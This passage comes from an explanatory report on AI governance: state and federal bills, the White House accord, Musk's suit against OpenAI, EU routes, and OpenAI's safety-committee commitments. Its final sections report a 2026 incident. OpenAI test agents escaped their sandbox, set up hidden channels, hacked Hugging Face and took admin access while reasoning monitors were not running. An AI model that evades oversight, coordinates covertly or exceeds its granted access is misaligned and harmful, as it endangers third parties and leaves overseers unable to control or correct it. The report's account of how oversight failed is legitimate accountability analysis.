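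SB 53 has since made specific commitments riskier, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer "may consider" to a firm promise. New York's law requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which gives officials more grounds to reject a vague framework. New York's new office can also write rules on what developers must report or publish, a power SB 53 does not give California's emergency office.

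### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Later announcements name SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

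The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan that relies on internal controls and independent audits, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that it covers board oversight.

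In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the 31st, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies must also form internal safety teams by the end of December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January. The companies must therefore hire auditors before the standards that auditors could use to judge their controls are due.

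The accord covers management and audits, but it does not address ownership or give the government a veto over releases. Its promises may still have some legal weight in California, where SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company announced an independent audit of those risks and then prevented the auditor from doing the work, the attorney general could argue that the announcement broke the law.

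### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers might find it hard to predict what would lead the government to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

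The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene most in developers' internal operations. It would place government evaluators inside developers and let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, a long time when developers release new models every few months.

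| Proposal | Ownership | Management | Audit or evaluation | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No rule | Safety teams, internal controls and board oversight | Outside auditors | No government veto |
| FRONTIER Act | No main provision | No binding safety standards | Government-run system of evaluations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | No main provision | No main provision | Government-run system of evaluations | Approval needed in advance |
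| SAFE AI Act | No main provision | Possible limits on the pace of development | Government evaluators inside the company | Government can block dangerous models |

Requiring advance approval would change who controls a developer's most important decisions, even if its owners and directors stayed the same. Under the MONITOR Act, a founder who held every vote and had the board's unanimous support could not release an advanced model without the government's consent. Whether this made releases safer would depend on what the officials wanted, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

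### What the companies want, and whom it would help

Developers have lobbied for their own proposals. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law for companies with roughly $100 million or more in annual revenue or $1 billion or more in annual spending on research or capital investment. It would have covered more companies than SB 53's revenue test, including some that spend heavily but have little revenue. The next month OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets developers comply through a federal standard only for incident reports, and only if that standard is at least as strict.

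David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He argued that the state laws the company encouraged were hurting start-ups. A fixed compliance cost would weigh more on smaller companies: a hypothetical $5 million a year would equal 1% of revenue for a developer that earned $500 million and 0.01% for one that earned $50 billion.

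But the complaint does not fit SB 53 very well, since a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties unless a larger company controls it. It would fit the MONITOR Act better if the approval process were slow and expensive. A large developer could afford to hold a finished model for months, while a new competitor might run out of money. Developers that publish their model weights could face an especially strict review, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

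Anthropic later drew the opposite criticism. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under consideration. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) explains that evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government would have had to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The draft contained no important rule on ownership.

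It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. How much this would help established developers depends on which laws the final version overrode. If it overrode the duties that apply only above $500 million in revenue, the largest companies would get the savings, and start-ups that never had those duties would gain nothing.

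## How lawsuits and public campaigns reach regulators

Competitors, donors and campaign groups also try to influence how the authorities treat frontier developers. Some write to officials, and others go to court. The largest of these lawsuits was Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which he lost in May 2026 without a ruling on his main accusation.

### A donor's claim over a charity

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. He sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, withdrew that case in June and sued again in federal court in August. In its request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) counted 26 claims by Musk and his company xAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed 13 of them, including breach of an express contract, false advertising and racketeering. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's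 president, Greg Brockman, lasted until the verdict.

One claim was breach of charitable trust. Someone who accepts property for a specific charitable purpose must use it for that purpose, and Musk said he had given his money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. The other claim was unjust enrichment, which lets a court take away a benefit it would be unfair for someone to keep, even if nobody broke a contract. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had used a charity to make themselves rich. He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI breach the trust.

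Reports put the amount Musk sought at $134 billion (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026) or $150 billion (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The money would have gone to charity, not to Musk. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. The attorneys general had left the choice of directors to the OpenAI Foundation, so in seeking Altman's removal, Musk was asking for more than they had obtained.

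He first had to show that the law allowed him to sue. Traditionally, the attorney general enforces a charity's purpose, and a donor has no more right to do so than anyone else. OpenAI's lawyers relied on a 1964 California Supreme Court decision, which they read as limiting such lawsuits to people with a definite interest in the charity's property, such as a trustee or someone to whom it would return.

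They also argued that the money was no longer Musk's when it reached OpenAI. He had given some of it to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that owns the gift while the donor only recommends where it should go. Other donations had gone through YC, a nonprofit that accepted money on OpenAI's behalf. Musk had received tax benefits for giving up control of the money, and in OpenAI's view he could not now reclaim that control.

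Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she reasoned that many charitable trusts would become harder to enforce if donors who used an intermediary lost their right to sue. Other judges don't have to follow her, but if they do, large donors could challenge a charity that an attorney general has decided to leave alone.

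Legal experts disagree about whether donors should have that power. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit. The argument in favor is that an attorney general has a limited staff and may not want to fight a large local employer, while a founding donor knows what people promised at the time and may be able to pay for years of litigation.

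Musk's case shows the drawback. He owned a competitor, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. OpenAI called his lawsuit an attempt to slow down a rival. Two months after the bid, Bonta's office declined to let him sue in the attorney general's place.

### What the jury decided, and what nobody did

The judge had given a preliminary view in March 2025, when she refused to halt OpenAI's conversion. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up". If there was one, she added, the balance would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs". *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* took this as a sign that the central accusation could succeed if the right party sued. The attorneys general were that party, and they would also have had less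 trouble with the question of whether a trust existed, because charity law protects a nonprofit's assets whether or not a donor attached conditions.

The recapitalisation was complete by the time of the trial in April and May 2026. The jury's role was only advisory. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She had always said she would accept the verdict, according to Michigan Public (2026), and she thought substantial evidence supported it.

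Goldman reports that Musk had three years to sue. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so he could not rely on any wrong he knew or should have known about before August 2021. But Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019. According to OpenAI's lawyers, Musk replied by asking Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment was public by July 2019.

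The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the case left all of these undecided:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust
- whether OpenAI breached it by building a for-profit business
- whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped.

The court also did not rule on whether the recapitalisation served the nonprofit's purpose, so the verdict does not show whether Bonta and Jennings were right to accept it.

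Missing the deadline also affects only Musk. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so he would have until around 2029 to challenge events of 2019. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised not to object to the recapitalisation, but he could perhaps still sue over what came before it.

Musk said the day after the verdict that he would appeal. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as saying that the decision created "a precedent to loot charities". The decision set no such precedent, because the court never reached that question. The appeal goes to the Ninth Circuit, where cases often take a year or more, and appeals judges rarely overturn a finding of fact such as when someone should have discovered a wrong. The judges would also have to agree that Musk had the right to sue in federal court, so OpenAI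 could win on its argument about the donor-advised funds. If Musk won, he would probably get another hearing on his claims, not an immediate change in who runs OpenAI.

### From the courtroom to Congress and the SEC

The lawsuit drew in authorities well before the trial. Jennings told the court in December 2024 that she was conducting her own review. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement on the antitrust claims, arguing that a claim over a director shared between competitors does not automatically end when the director resigns. They took no position on the facts. The judge later dismissed the Clayton Act claim against OpenAI.

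The trial also made public some financial interests that OpenAI, as a private company, did not have to disclose. According to court filings, Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Brockman also held stakes in two start-ups that Altman had backed and a share of Altman's family fund.

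A chief executive who owns part of a supplier can profit from a deal that is bad for the developer. The board can prevent this only if it knows about the stake.

On 8 May 2026, ten days before the verdict, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest. He asked for two things by 22 May:

- a briefing from an officer who oversees the audit committee that reviews directors' and executives' conflicts
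- all documents and communications since 2015 about that committee and about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies.

Comer's footnotes help show where the inquiry came from. He cited a Reuters report on the trial for Brockman's stakes and the allegation that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable goals. For most of the rest, he cited a Wall Street Journal article of 16 April, published before the trial began. He did not mention the $2 billion total. The trial evidence strengthened his letter, but he could have written most of it from the Journal's reporting.

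The article's main example was Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million. He reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion, but the new valuation would have multiplied the paper value of existing shares, including Altman's. Comer said he was investigating whether companies use nonprofits' money to inflate valuations in this way.

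Around the same time, ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to the SEC, which was preparing to review OpenAI's stock market listing. They claimed that Altman had "a history of self-dealing" (West Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). They asked for especially strict scrutiny of OpenAI's filings, partly to protect the state pension funds that might buy its shares.

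California and Delaware, which supervise the OpenAI Foundation, did not join. The ten attorneys general wrote on behalf of investors, and part of their request went beyond the SEC's power to require disclosure. They said the SEC must not let the apparent misconduct continue after a listing.

*Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that both moves followed the Journal's April article and coincided with Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's approaching listing is another explanation. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* notes that an investor group had asked the SEC to examine the filings of SpaceX, Musk's own company, nearly a week earlier. SpaceX was therefore attracting similar letters without any such trial.

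OpenAI did not immediately comment on the attorneys general's letter, and it has published no detailed answer to either request. It called Musk's case baseless and part of a pattern of harassment. By early December 2026 neither the committee nor the SEC had announced any findings about Altman's investments. Comer had sent a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI faced no immediate penalty for refusing. The SEC would check what OpenAI's prospectus disclosed about dealings with Altman's companies even if nobody had written to the agency.

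Several states later subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to AP's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. The subpoena is not evidence that the conflict-of-interest inquiries had progressed.

### Lawsuits over what developers build

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a San Francisco court to stop the development of the most advanced AI models. The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include Public Citizen, the children's safety group Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They named both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so an order could bind the business and the body that appoints its directors.

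The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including building artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Some of their evidence comes from the companies, including executives' warnings about catastrophe and a passage from Anthropic's amended prospectus, filed two days earlier, on whether the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from an AI disaster. The private lawsuit therefore uses evidence disclosed under SEC rules.

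The nonprofits face a problem similar to Musk's, because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property as a result of the practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter a threat to its mission, which gives the four nonprofits a plausible argument. They must then persuade a judge to halt an entire line of research because of harm that has mostly not happened yet. No court had ruled when Bot Mutiny reported on the case, and the complaint does not propose changing who controls any of the companies.

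Bonta can use the same law without showing any loss, and can also seek civil penalties. He did so in his own case against OpenAI that month.

State officials asked courts to restrict AI development before campaigners sued to halt it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes two such efforts. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued OpenAI and sought, among other things, to bar self-improving models unless the company could ensure that they shared human values.

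After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have been the reason for the pause, because the judge had not ruled on the request and OpenAI's agents had been breaking into outside systems since at least May.

These efforts overlap somewhat with the earlier campaign over OpenAI's structure. Tyler Whitmer, one of the organisers of Not For Private Gain, and Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represent the four nonprofits.

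Musk's AI company is also suing OpenAI in Texas on antitrust grounds over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports that the company settled with Apple in September 2026 but kept suing OpenAI. OpenAI asked to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might weaken the remaining claims. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the judge refused. The case concerns access to customers, not control of OpenAI, but it shows that a competitor can bring an antitrust claim without waiting for the FTC.

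### Did campaigners save the nonprofit's control?

The clearest apparent success for campaigners is OpenAI's decision of 5 May 2025 to keep its nonprofit in control. Public Citizen had been asking Bonta to investigate since early 2024. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* shows how campaigners can use a lawsuit, since the group cited Musk's allegations when it wrote to Bonta again. Bonta's investigation began around spring 2024, so these letters may have helped prompt it, but the board crisis of November 2023 had already given him a reason to look at OpenAI.

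The pressure increased in April 2025, when the coalition of California nonprofits petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets and Not For Private Gain published its open letter to both attorneys general. That month, twelve former OpenAI employees also asked the court for permission to file a brief in Musk's case. OpenAI changed its plan within weeks.

Timing alone cannot settle the cause, because several other things were happening that spring:

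| Possible reason for the change | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The attorneys general insisted | OpenAI and Delaware both credited talks with them, and they could have sued | Does not show what persuaded the officials |
| Campaigners won the argument | Their letters came shortly before, and OpenAI mentioned "civic leaders" | Neither attorney general credited them |
| Musk's lawsuit made the first plan risky | The judge's order of March 2025 took the charitable trust claim seriously | She had refused to block the plan |
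| Musk's bid made the plan expensive | It suggested a high price for the nonprofit's control, which the first plan would have ended | OpenAI rejected the bid and did not give this reason |

"Civic leaders" may refer to the commission of community leaders that OpenAI had set up in April to advise on its charitable work, rather than to the campaigners.

The attorneys general are the best-supported explanation, since both sides credited their talks and only the attorneys general could threaten a lawsuit that a court could not dismiss for lack of standing. It is less clear whether they would have insisted on nonprofit control without the campaigns. Jennings was already reviewing the plan with her own advisers, and a charity regulator would naturally question ending a charity's control of its main asset.

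Official documents are better evidence of influence than the timing of events. OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's petition in detail later in May 2025, so Bonta had their written account of the nonprofit's powers before he agreed to the final terms. The petition did not secure the coalition's main demand, an independent charity.

Comparing the campaigns' demands with the results also gives mixed evidence of their influence. The mission-only rule for safety and security decisions partly meets a specific demand that Not For Private Gain made in May, though the attorneys general's lawyers could have spotted the same gap on their own. No campaign had prioritized keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California, so that condition probably came from Bonta's office.

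The attorneys general's own concern about ChatGPT's young users is also a strong alternative explanation for the safety conditions. AP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reports that they sent their September letter days after meeting OpenAI's legal team in Delaware. They might have demanded stronger safety oversight even if nobody had campaigned about OpenAI's structure.

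During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, and asked about links to Musk. Both groups denied that he funded them. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding out whether a competitor was paying its critics, but answering a subpoena may be expensive for a small organisation and might discourage it from criticising the company again.

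### How outsiders can reach the EU's AI Office

The EU AI Act gives outsiders several formal ways to influence the Commission, though each is open to different people.

The drafting of the code of practice was the broadest opportunity for outside groups to comment. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on drafts between September 2024 and July 2025, in a process chaired by thirteen independent experts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which gave them more direct access than most campaigners had. The drafting was the best chance to raise questions about who holds power inside developers, but the final code has no rule on who should own a developer or appoint its directors.

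The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. A campaigner cannot issue an alert but could send evidence to the panel's members.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint with the AI Office. They must identify the model's provider, describe the facts and explain which part of the Act they think the provider broke. A European software company could complain, for instance, that a developer had not given it the required information about a model, but not merely that one founder had most of the developer's votes. Anyone else can complain to a national authority, but that authority does not supervise developers of general-purpose models.

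The AI Office also opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected breaches anonymously and in any official EU language. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act. It may offer little protection to someone who works in San Francisco under an American contract.

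Among people outside government, whistleblowers are the most likely to bring regulators evidence about who controls a developer. Suppose an employee of Larkspur, the invented developer, reports that the two founders overruled its risk committee and ordered a release. The founders' votes would not break the Act, but the report could show that the committee had no real power. The AI Office could then ask whether Larkspur was actually managing systemic risk.

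None of these routes has publicly produced a case about who controls a developer. Alerts and whistleblower reports can stay confidential, so the AI Office may know more than it has announced. Control clearly came up in only one EU consultation, in which the Commission's competition staff invited comments on generative AI in January 2024. When it announced the consultation, the Commission also said it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI fell under the merger rules.

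## Checking whether promised controls work

When an attorney general accepts a company's promises instead of going to court, someone has to check whether the company keeps them. OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, so there is now a year of evidence about its promises to California and Delaware.

Both detailed public assessments of that year come from OpenAI's critics. Not For Private Gain (2026) published one in September. *OpenAI Report Card* came out around the anniversary, from campaigners who had told Bonta in May that the board structure did not sufficiently protect independent oversight. Both groups want the attorneys general to do more, so they have a reason to stress failures. Not For Private Gain still gives OpenAI credit in places, and its ratings of 20 commitments are fairly cautious:

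| Rating in September 2026 | Commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters still in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorney general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Staff and resources for the Foundation |
| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up only of independent directors |
| Too early to judge | 2 | A yearly public report on the mission |

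"Presumed compliant" mostly means that nothing public suggested a breach. So critics with strong reason to look hard could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the promises, and they found no definite breach.

### Delaying a release

The Safety and Security Committee's best-known power is to halt a model's release. Convincing evidence that this power works would be a case where management wanted to release a model, the committee refused, and the model stayed unreleased until someone fixed the problem.

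Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, came close to describing such a case when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had also delayed other releases by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is sworn testimony that the committee has affected releases, which answers the complaint that nobody has tested its power. But the dates of the two delays and the reasons for them are not public. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, so both delays could have happened before OpenAI signed the memorandum. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that mattered little to OpenAI. The length of each delay would help to show which.

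### Who sits on which board

The promise of a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board is easier to check. OpenAI needed one by late October 2026, and on 9 September it announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former employee, was joining as a director. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on both boards, which would not have fulfilled the promise. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) mentions only the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee.

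The wording of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) leaves a small doubt about whether Christiano's appointment meets its terms. It requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, OpenAI had to take an existing director off the company's board, and hiring Christiano did not meet that requirement. If it means anyone who is a director at the deadline, he counts. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that he counts but calls the appointment the bare minimum.

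Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the OpenAI Group board too. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to remove a Group director who had ignored a safety warning, they would need votes from at least four people who serve on the Group board with that director. Two of the nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. They run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors in office before Christiano arrived as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

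A commercial tie does not prove that a director will put OpenAI's revenue first. A conflict-of-interest policy works if directors with a stake in a decision stay out of it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. Minutes recording who discussed and approved that contract would be better evidence of whether the policy works than its text.

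### Staff and the mission report

The Foundation was promised the people and resources it reasonably needs. It would be easy to verify that this promise was being kept if the Safety and Security Committee had its own analysts, budget and lawyers, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff assigned to oversight. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the recapitalisation, and still had no chief executive in September.

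One of those hires, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, leads the Foundation's work on AI resilience. OpenAI says in its update on the Foundation that this work involves supporting independent testing, industry standards and safety research. That may be useful, but it is different from checking OpenAI Group's decisions. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

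The Foundation's board makes the final decision on what the Foundation needs, so it could probably get analysts for the committee if it asked. The committee may also get help from OpenAI Group's employees, but it would then rely on information from people whose work it is supposed to check.

The promised annual report could answer many of these questions. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and none seems to have appeared since. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without naming a date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the committee used its authority, how it learned of safety incidents and how much money and staff it receives. A report about the Foundation's grants alone might satisfy the memorandum's wording, because OpenAI only has to "demonstrate" progress towards its mission.

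The mission contains little that can be measured. In Fortune (2026), the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim points out that neither the Foundation's mission nor OpenAI Group's mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for it. Directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, not shareholders' profits, but a director can still argue that humanity benefits most if OpenAI moves quickly. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar promises to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, although their structures are very different.

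### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied some of its private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

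Not For Private Gain reconstructed the following sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Used an improvised message board | A team noticed but did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Continued to act suspiciously | Responders traced the activity to a security evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
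| 4 July | Crashed an internal server | Staff repaired the server, and the message board disappeared as a side effect |
| 7 July | Found another way to communicate at about this time | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July, over a weekend | Attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice for about a week |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then realised that its models were responsible |
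| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its models' role |

OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it later acknowledged that they did not run on these evaluations.

In May, agents leaving one another messages may have seemed like a curiosity at the time. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then staff had connected suspicious behaviour to the evaluation and had seen agents crash a server. One employee admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

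#### Where was the committee?

OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes, or whether staff consulted it before restarting the tests. Kolter had not commented publicly by 11 September, according to a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

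The committee's authority covered these tests, since the memorandum gives it oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment". But the public evidence of its work concerns release decisions. A committee can review a finished model carefully before launch and still not learn that an agent escaped two months earlier.

A board committee could set rules in advance about which tests must have working monitors and which events staff must report to it within a day. Expecting the committee to decide whether engineers restart a server would be unreasonable. Management failed if staff ignored such rules, but if nobody had written any, the committee's oversight of development was weak, whatever its formal powers.

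Not For Private Gain cites the incident when it rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. That inference is weak without more evidence, because the rule governs what directors consider and the known decisions came from staff. Directors who cared only about the mission could still have allowed a bad outcome if they were badly informed. To prove a breach, Bonta would need something like a board paper that weighed the cost of delaying a model against the safety of continuing.

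### California's investigation and lawsuit

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident, and he served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had already issued a subpoena about the same intrusion in August, and that subpoena defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and its board members.

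On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in the Superior Court in San Francisco. The complaint describes the attack on Hugging Face as one of many incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents reached foreign government databases containing health information.

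Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. He has better access to OpenAI than any other official, and the memorandum entitles his office to quarterly meetings with senior staff and "timely information". Even so, by his account, neither the meetings nor the subpoenas produced a full list of incidents.

#### The two claims

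The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while knowingly running dangerous tests without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's admission about its monitors supports his argument. OpenAI could reply that it never promised to monitor every test, so the exact wording of its assurances will matter.

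A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as clean air or safe streets. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer. This claim is less certain because the agents attacked particular organisations, and the wider danger lies mostly in what future agents might do. But California courts have applied nuisance law well beyond noise and smoke, and once made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to remove it from old homes.

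Bonta is asking for an injunction, civil penalties and abatement (an order to end the nuisance). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists penalties instead. Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, or $2.5 billion if each of a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance counted separately.

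The injunction could matter more than the money. A court could order OpenAI to monitor its tests, report escapes and let an outside expert check that it does both. If OpenAI disobeyed, a judge could punish it for contempt of court, which is not possible under the memorandum.

#### Why the Foundation is a defendant

Bonta sued the Foundation, whose committee oversees safety, as well as OpenAI Group. He can therefore seek the committee's minutes and correspondence through the court, and the judge could order the Foundation to supervise more closely. But any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

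Naming the Foundation may also be ordinary legal caution. The Florida Attorney General had already named both organisations in June. The introduction to California's complaint refers to them together as "OpenAI" and does not accuse the committee of any separate failure. It quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which it attributes to current and former employees. The words come from the statement Christiano published when he joined the Foundation's board.

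The complaint's title does not cite charity law, and its introduction does not mention the memorandum. Bonta had practical reasons to choose other laws. The memorandum contains no penalties, several of its clauses are vague, and he would have had to show that OpenAI broke a particular one. He can still return to the same court later and accuse OpenAI of breaking the memorandum.

#### OpenAI's answer

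OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company took misaligned behaviour seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Johnson (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that evaluators have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. Not For Private Gain, however, attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to an outside supplier's configuration errors. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the company's own test environment and coordinated on a much larger scale, and OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.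 These differences give Bonta a reason to start with OpenAI, though they would not excuse ignoring the other developers.

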